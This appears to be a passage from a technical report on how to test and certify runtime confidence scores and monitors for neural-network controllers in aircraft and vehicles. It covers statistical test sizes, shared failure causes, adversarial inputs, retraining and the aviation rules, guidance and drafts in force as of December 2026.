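If a monitor misses a share *m* of failures, the chance that it catches all *n* independent failures in a test is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To support the claim that *m* is below some limit with 95 percent confidence, that chance must be at most 5 percent when *m* equals the limit:

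*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *m*)

For a limit of 10 percent, *n* is 29. The same formula applies to a controller's failure rate, with runs in place of failures.

| Claim, at 95 percent confidence | Cases needed with no misses or failures | Cases needed with one |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor catches at least 90 percent of failures | 29 failures | 46 failures |
| The monitor catches at least 99 percent of failures | 299 failures | 473 failures |
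| The controller fails in fewer than one run in 1,000 | About 3,000 runs | About 4,700 runs |

Engineers must choose the size of the test before it starts. If they keep adding cases until the result looks good, the statistical confidence in that result is lower than stated.

Collecting failures can take far longer than testing the monitor on them. If one run in 1,000 fails, collecting 299 natural failures takes about 299,000 runs. The cases must also be independent, and images of the same runway may not be. Dario and colleagues' 2,212 images show only 79 runways.

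Test conditions must also match service conditions. Suppose a vehicle completes 3,000 runs without a failure, 2,900 by day and 100 at night. The 100 night runs support only the claim that the failure rate at night is below 3 percent. If half of all service runs are at night, the overall failure rate could be about 1.5 percent, 15 times the 0.1 percent that the total of 3,000 suggests.

Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is no more than one per billion flight hours. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system meets this target would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a similar case, where the probability of failure is one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies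 under test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

Finding and fixing faults during the test does not avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell with each repair, and extended the trend to the required level. Reaching that level would mean finding 23 faults, and the last alone would take about 340,000 years to find. Simulators can run many copies faster than real time, but the measured failure rate then applies to the simulator. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that only fairly modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified.

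### Failures that the monitor also misses

Splitting the problem in two looks like a way to reduce the testing:

rate of undetected failures = controller's failure rate × share of those failures that the monitor misses

If the controller fails less than once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses fewer than one failure in 100, undetected failures occur less than once in 100,000 hours. Testing the two parts separately requires about 3,000 hours for the controller and 299 failures for the monitor, while testing the combination directly would require about 300,000 hours.

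The calculation is correct only if the miss rate was measured on the failures that this controller has in service. Suppose engineers inject camera faults, and the monitor misses 1 percent of them. In service, 30 percent of the controller's failures come from camera faults. The other 70 percent come from misread lane markings, and the monitor misses 40 percent of those. The true miss rate is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 40, or about 28 percent. Engineers can correct for this if they know how common each type of failure is and have tested the monitor on every type, but the calculation is most likely to omit failures that nobody thought to inject.

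Multiplying the controller's failure rate by the monitor's average miss rate also hides shared causes. Suppose the controller fails once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one failure in 100 in clear weather. If half of the controller's failures happen in dense fog that also blinds the monitor, undetected failures occur about once in 2,000 hours instead of once in 100,000. Shared training data, sensors, power supplies or software libraries can have the same effect.

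Dario and colleagues found that, under heavy Gaussian noise, the error monitor rejected 46 percent of the network's correct results but only 6 percent of its wrong ones, so an alarm meant the network was probably right. They attribute the monitor's weakness on altered images to its dependence on the network. One likely reason is that the monitor checks the values behind each detected runway, so it has nothing to check when noise prevents the network from detecting any.

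To look for shared causes, engineers should apply each disturbance before the signal divides, so that it reaches both the controller and the monitor. They can then compare how often the monitor raises an alarm when the controller is wrong and when it is right. Using a separate type of sensor helps, but it doesn't guarantee independence. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can't establish that separate pieces of software fail independently at the failure rates aviation requires, because the test would have to run long enough to observe both failing together, and that happens too rarely to measure.

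### Inputs that someone has designed to fool both

An attacker can make small changes to an image that cause a network to fail with high confidence. Guérin and colleagues included three standard attacks in their tests, but these targeted only the network. An attacker who knows about the monitor can adjust the pixels to increase the steering error while keeping the alarm score below its threshold. An ensemble gives limited protection, since the attacker can look for a change that shifts all its members' outputs by the same amount.

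Random tests provide little evidence about this threat. If only one in a trillion small changes to an image fools both components, random sampling will almost never find it, but an attacker can search for it. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) recommend RoMA, a statistical method that estimates how often random disturbances make a network fail. They state that its results don't cover malicious attacks and depend on how the tester samples the disturbances.

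Security testers should attack the controller and monitor together, with full knowledge of both, and report how much they changed the inputs and how much computing the attacks used. A monitor that resists one attack may still fail against a stronger one. If the monitor also uses a different kind of physical measurement, such as laser distance in addition to camera images, an attacker has to manipulate two sensors at once.

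### Retesting after each retraining

Retraining can make a controller safer but its monitor less effective. Terrosi and colleagues saved their driving network at five points during training and tested each version on 2,400 simulated trips, using the same monitor throughout. The table compares the second version with the fifth, which was the safest without a monitor.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, no monitor (second / fifth) | Crashes prevented by monitor (second / fifth) | Crashes per km, with monitor (second / fifth) |
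|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 / 0.29 | 76% / 57% | 0.120 / 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 / 0.32 | 73% / 54% | 0.130 / 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 / 0.51 | 75% / 60% | 0.173 / 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 / 0.55 | 74% / 60% | 0.192 / 0.220 |

At every traffic level, the fifth version crashed less often than the second when neither had the monitor, but more often when both did. Extra training had taught the network to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, so a larger share of the remaining crashes were ones the monitor couldn't prevent. Anyone who assumed that the monitor was still as effective would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate with the monitor by 39 percent.

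These cars crashed far more often than would be allowed for any real vehicle, and the difference in normal traffic is small enough that it could be due to chance. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not that it is common, but that is enough to rule out reusing an old miss rate without checking it.

After each retraining, engineers should repeat the tests on recorded data and in simulation, reset the threshold, and again run the score without acting on it before they return it to use. Hardware timing results may still hold if the network's size and the computer are unchanged. Engineers can use a library of old failures to check that earlier problems have not returned, but not to measure the new miss rate, because the retrained controller may no longer fail in those situations.

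## Presenting the evidence to a certifying authority

Jacklin and colleagues point out that authorities certify airborne software only as part of the equipment for a particular aircraft, so they don't approve a confidence score on its own. A developer has to show what the score contributes to the safety of that aircraft, and good results from a different one are weak evidence.

### What the authority must be persuaded of

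The developer begins by stating precisely what the score is meant to do. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggested questions for regulators to ask applicants, including which decisions a system may influence and what nobody should use it for. An authority can test the statement "The score triggers the brakes when the network's estimate of the centre line is wrong by more than two metres", whereas "The score indicates how reliable the network is" answers neither question. The developer should also state exclusions, for example that pilots must not use the score to judge whether a runway is clear.

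The authority also needs to know the conditions under which the score holds. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend writing them down as a contract between software components. The contract lists assumptions, such as sensor quality, weather and delay, and what the output must satisfy when they hold, including its calibration. If an assumption fails, the component should report "unknown" instead of passing on a number.

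Experts usually write the operational design domain by hand and may miss combinations of conditions. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build it from recorded conditions instead. Each record *i* gives a new condition *x* an affinity *a_i*(*x*), which is 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. The overall affinity is

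*a*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *a*₁(*x*)) × (1 − *a*₂(*x*)) × …

Two nearby records with affinities of 0.5 and 0.4 have a combined affinity of 0.7. If the threshold is 0.6, the new condition is inside the domain, although neither record alone would be enough. The same data always produce the same boundary, so an authority can reproduce it. Conformal prediction sets the threshold and limits how often the boundary excludes valid conditions, but it doesn't limit how often the boundary admits invalid ones, apart from those already on record.

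The next part of the evidence is a list of failure modes. A score can be too high, too low, late, missing or stuck at an old value. Conventional software can catch a late or missing score by checking the time stamp on each reading, but it can't detect that a fresh reading of 0.97 should have been 0.3.

Finally, the developer states the safety credit claimed for the score, meaning the reduction in risk that the safety assessment attributes to it. Aviation engineers assign each function a design assurance level from A, where failure would be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Higher levels require more rigorous development and checking. The table applies the usual limits for large passenger aircraft to a learned controller that fails once in 1,000 flight hours, assuming that the fallback always succeeds after an alarm. The last column gives the number of independent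 failures needed to support the claim with 95 percent confidence.

| Worst effect of an undetected failure | Usual level | Highest acceptable rate | Largest share of failures the score may miss | Test failures needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million hours | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in a billion hours | 1 in a million | About 3 million |

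Claiming credit against a major failure is within reach of a well-funded test programme. For the other two, testing alone won't provide the evidence.

Levy and Perl want all regulators of high-risk AI to follow the same order as aviation regulators. The authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs, and the developer would then use tests to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. Levy and Perl argue that the EU, US and Chinese AI frameworks regulate risk without giving a number for how much is acceptable. On small collision-avoidance networks, their statistical method came within 1 percent of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. The method relies on the network's scores following a normal distribution, at least after a mathematical adjustment, which they acknowledge isn't always the case.

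### An assurance argument for one score

An assurance argument is a set of claims, each supported by evidence, that together support one main claim. The example below is for the taxiing aircraft described earlier, with a score based on disagreement among five networks that estimate the position of the centre line. The figures are illustrative. The main claim is:

*In daylight, on dry pavement and at up to 5 metres per second, the score and the automatic brakes stop the aircraft within 12.2 metres of the centre line in at least 98 percent of the cases in which the networks' error would have taken it further.*

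| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The score has control of the brakes only in the stated conditions | Conventional checks of speed, daylight and reported surface condition | A wet patch that nobody has reported |
| 2. The alarm comes within 0.6 seconds in at least 99 percent of failures (weakest link) | 299 closed-loop failures on the aircraft's own computer, with no misses | Failures in service differ from those in the test |
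| 3. After an alarm, the aircraft stops in time in at least 99 percent of cases | 299 stops at the highest permitted speed and weight, all in time | Worn brakes |
| 4. A camera fault that misleads the networks does not also silence the alarm | Tests that disturb the image before it reaches any of the networks | A fault that the tests left out |
| 5. Unnecessary stops do not create a similar danger | 300 hours of silent operation without a false alarm, and a rule on spacing between aircraft | Closer traffic than in the trial |
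| 6. The installed software is the software that the engineers tested | Version records and a comparison of outputs on stored images | Retraining without new tests |

The main claim is for 98 percent because the alarm and the brakes must both work, and 0.99 × 0.99 is about 0.98. Confidence also drops: if the developer is 95 percent confident in each of the two claims, the confidence that both hold is only about 90 percent.

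Claim 2 is the weakest because it depends on the test failures resembling those in service. Suppose one service failure in ten involves a repainted centre line that misleads all five networks in the same way, so the score misses it. Even if the score misses only 1 percent of the other failures, it misses about 11 percent of all failures.

A second learned detector could look for unfamiliar markings, but it would bring its own training and assurance problem and need its own operational design domain. Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their method for these reasons. The developer of the taxiing system would do better either to claim credit only for camera faults and leave other errors to a GPS monitor, or to collect enough real failures to show how common each kind is.

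### Binding rules, guidance and drafts

Aviation law mostly sets the level of safety an aircraft must reach, while guidance and standards describe acceptable ways to show that it does. The table gives the position at the start of December 2026.

| Document | Status | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since 1 August 2024, with obligations phased in | Binding, but reaches aircraft through aviation rules |
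| EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | Published 10 November 2025 | Proposal |
| EASA's AI Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Published March 2024 | Guidance, which EASA can apply to individual projects |
| EASA's AI Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Published 3 June 2026; comments closed 12 August | Draft guidance |
| ED-324/ARP6983, from EUROCAE and SAE | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | None yet |
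| FAA Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance | Published 2024 | Strategy |
| ASTM F3269 | Published; November 2021 edition | Voluntary standard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024 | Voluntary specification |

The AI Act is the only law in the table. Its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA's first step towards such rules is Notice 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice, applying the framework to each area of aviation, would follow in 2026. EASA's summary of its work for the September conference mentions only the first notice.

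Until the rules are final, an applicant in Europe works from the concept papers. Issue 2 states that it is not "definitive or detailed guidance", but EASA can refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document that settles a question for one project. An applicant may therefore have to address Issue 2 during certification, even though it isn't law.

Valentin and colleagues find that EASA, in Issue 2, wants monitoring of the network's input, its output, and its internal representation of the situation. The operational design domain and uncertainty estimates help with the first two. For the third, Valentin and colleagues offer their runway monitor, which bases its decision on 34 of the 512 visual features they extracted from the network. They classed 78 percent of those 34 as relating to the runway rather than to the style of the image. An inspector can examine 34 features, but this doesn't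 prove that the monitor catches the network's errors. *CoDANN II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft, covers uncertainty estimation and its validation as part of the safety assessment.

The FAA starts from individual applications. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare the two approaches in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They report that the FAA has told industry to expect requirements, and evidence, on six characteristics of a trained model:

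- precision, or how closely the output matches the expected output in the data
- behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain
- expected error in use
- level of confidence, "a quantitative statistical assessment" of how good the output is
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- completeness of the data

The fourth item comes closer than anything else in these aviation documents to requiring a confidence score, but it does not make clear whether the FAA means a live score or a figure from testing. An applicant should settle this with the FAA before designing the tests. The roadmap sets no detailed certification rules. The FAA agrees a means of compliance for each novel project in an Issue Paper, the American counterpart of EASA's review item.

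The standard ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to bring the two approaches together. It is being developed by a joint committee of EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment standards, and SAE, an American engineering standards organisation. In August 2025, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026, with supporting information and use cases to follow by June 2027. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A or B.

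The draft requires developers to show that the model still performs as it did in training once it is on the aircraft's computer. For a confidence score, this should include showing that the score is still calibrated. Engineers often store a network's weights with fewer digits to save memory, and this rounding could push some scores across the alarm threshold even when its effect is too small to change the steering.

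The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on the development process and includes too little on evaluating the finished model. This objection is a good one for confidence scores, because a developer can follow every step of a careful process and still produce a score that misses most failures.

ASTM F3269 sets out an architecture for runtime assurance and leaves the choice of signals to the designer. The taxiing monitor by He and colleagues is based on this architecture and can read the network's confidence values alongside high-integrity outside data, such as the pilot's inputs and redundant sensors.

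ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. It extends the existing standards on functional safety (ISO 26262) and on hazards that arise without any component failing (ISO 21448). It includes guidance on assurance arguments and on measures during operation, and a runtime score is one such measure. It is a publicly available specification rather than a full ISO standard, and ISO must decide within a few years whether to renew it, convert it or withdraw it. Following it can support a manufacturer's safety case but doesn't replace the legal approval a vehicle needs.

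### Why adapting networks are harder to approve

In their 2005 discussion of DO-178B, Jacklin and colleagues saw the main difficulty as proving that learning would converge quickly and stay stable. Another difficulty is the number of sets of weights, since the F-15's networks, at 80 updates a second, could go through 288,000 in an hour's flight. A frozen network has only one set, and every calibration run, threshold and timing test refers to it. For an adapting network, the developer must show that the score is valid for every set of weights the network might reach.

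Some checking methods work only on frozen networks. Jacklin and colleagues describe rule extraction, which turns a trained network's behaviour into a list of "if-then" rules. Engineers can then check whether the rules still describe the network in service. But if the network is supposed to change, a broken rule might mean either that it has failed or that it has adapted correctly. Jacklin and colleagues also did not expect combining methods to solve the problem, because nobody knows how much more confidence several tools justify than one.

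Since then, regulators have opened a route to approval for frozen networks, but mostly not for adapting ones. DO-178C has replaced DO-178B, but Bezzecchi and colleagues note that it still assumes explicitly specified behaviour and deterministic tests. One of its standard checks is whether the tests have exercised every part of the code, which gives an assessor almost no information about a neural network because a single input can exercise all of the code. The new guidance fills such gaps for networks that are trained before service. The FAA's roadmap separates "learned" AI from "learning" AI and limits initial approvals to learned AI. EASA will initially accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples.

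EASA (2026) has added reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, to Proposed Issue 3, along with advanced automation that may operate with no human present. EUROCAE plans a report on reinforcement learning by June 2027. But a network can finish its trial and error in a simulator and enter service with fixed weights, so these documents don't necessarily help certify a network that learns in flight.

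A developer who needs adaptation can avoid having to trust the learning by limiting the network's corrections. If engineers can prove that any correction within the limits is safe, the authority needs evidence about the limiter, not the weights. The F-15's floating limiter followed this approach. It works less well after serious damage, when the aircraft may need corrections larger than the limits allow. A developer could also let the network learn during flight without acting on the results, then test and freeze the new weights on the ground before the next flight. Each flight would then use fixed weights, but the adaptation could not help during the flight in which the damage occurs.

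### Safety credit or advisory use

A developer can ask the authority to rely on the score, or can base the safety claim on a conventional monitor and treat the score as extra information.

The case for relying on the score is strongest where no conventional sensor can detect the danger. At an airfield without radio guidance, a camera-based landing system may have no independent measurement of the runway's position. If the score is the only warning of a bad estimate, the aircraft depends on it even if it is called advisory. A score can also warn earlier than a limit on position or speed.

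In return, the developer has to assure the score to the level of the failure it guards against. EASA will not at first accept machine learning in items at level A or B, and ED-324 will not cover them, so for now a developer could realistically seek credit for a learned score only against major or minor failures. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that a learned component gets no reduction in level merely for being part of a larger system. A score computed with a simple formula has to meet the same requirement if its inputs come from the network. The Gaussian process score for robot policies, for instance, applies ordinary arithmetic to features that the policy computes.

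Conventional avionics already include a self-assessment score that receives safety credit. A certified GPS receiver can calculate a protection level, a bound on its own position error, and warn the pilot when the bound is too large for that stage of the flight. It derives the bound from the positions of the satellites and a well-studied model of signal errors. Neural networks have no comparable model of their errors, and no approved aircraft system appears to rely on a network's confidence score for safety credit. Mühlegg and colleagues flight-tested a consistency monitor for an adaptive controller on a quadcopter, but a test on a small drone is far from certification.

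With a conventional monitor, engineers can use methods that authorities already accept. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) argue in *GURU* that a model's own confidence is useful evidence about unfamiliar inputs but can't serve as the independent check, because it shares the model's blind spots. They work for a company that builds systems on this principle, so they have a commercial interest in it. The repainted centre line still supports their argument, because a GPS monitor would detect the drift even while the five networks' outputs agreed.

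In the F-15, the clearest flight-tested example, a limiter and fixed limits protected the aircraft from the network, and the safety of the flights did not depend on the Confidence Tool. But permission for a research flight with a test pilot is much narrower than approval for passenger service.

The closest approved case is a neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who decide whether to follow the advice. It replaces a slower conventional calculation. Collins described the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process to the FAA, and provided test results. The FAA then approved an Issue Paper that sets out how such evidence can meet its requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, call the project a pathfinder. The approval is a precedent for an advisory network at level D, but not for relying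 on a confidence score or letting a network move the controls.

An advisory score still needs some assurance. EASA warns that people may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. A pilot who sees 98 percent on the display may hesitate when the conventional monitor sounds an alarm. Where the system acts on the score automatically, a simple design rule limits the damage. The score may add a warning or slow the vehicle, but it may never cancel or delay an alarm from the conventional monitor. A wrongly high score then leaves the monitor's protection intact. A wrongly low score slows the vehicle unnecessarily, and the safety assessment still has to cover that.

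For most developers, advisory use is the better place to start. It fits the FAA's preference for beginning with less critical functions, and it lets developers collect readings in real service without the safety claim depending on the score. Developers who later want certification credit for the score should record every reading together with the network's version and the conventional monitor's measurements. Without an independent record of what happened, they will learn only how often the score was high, even after years of service.
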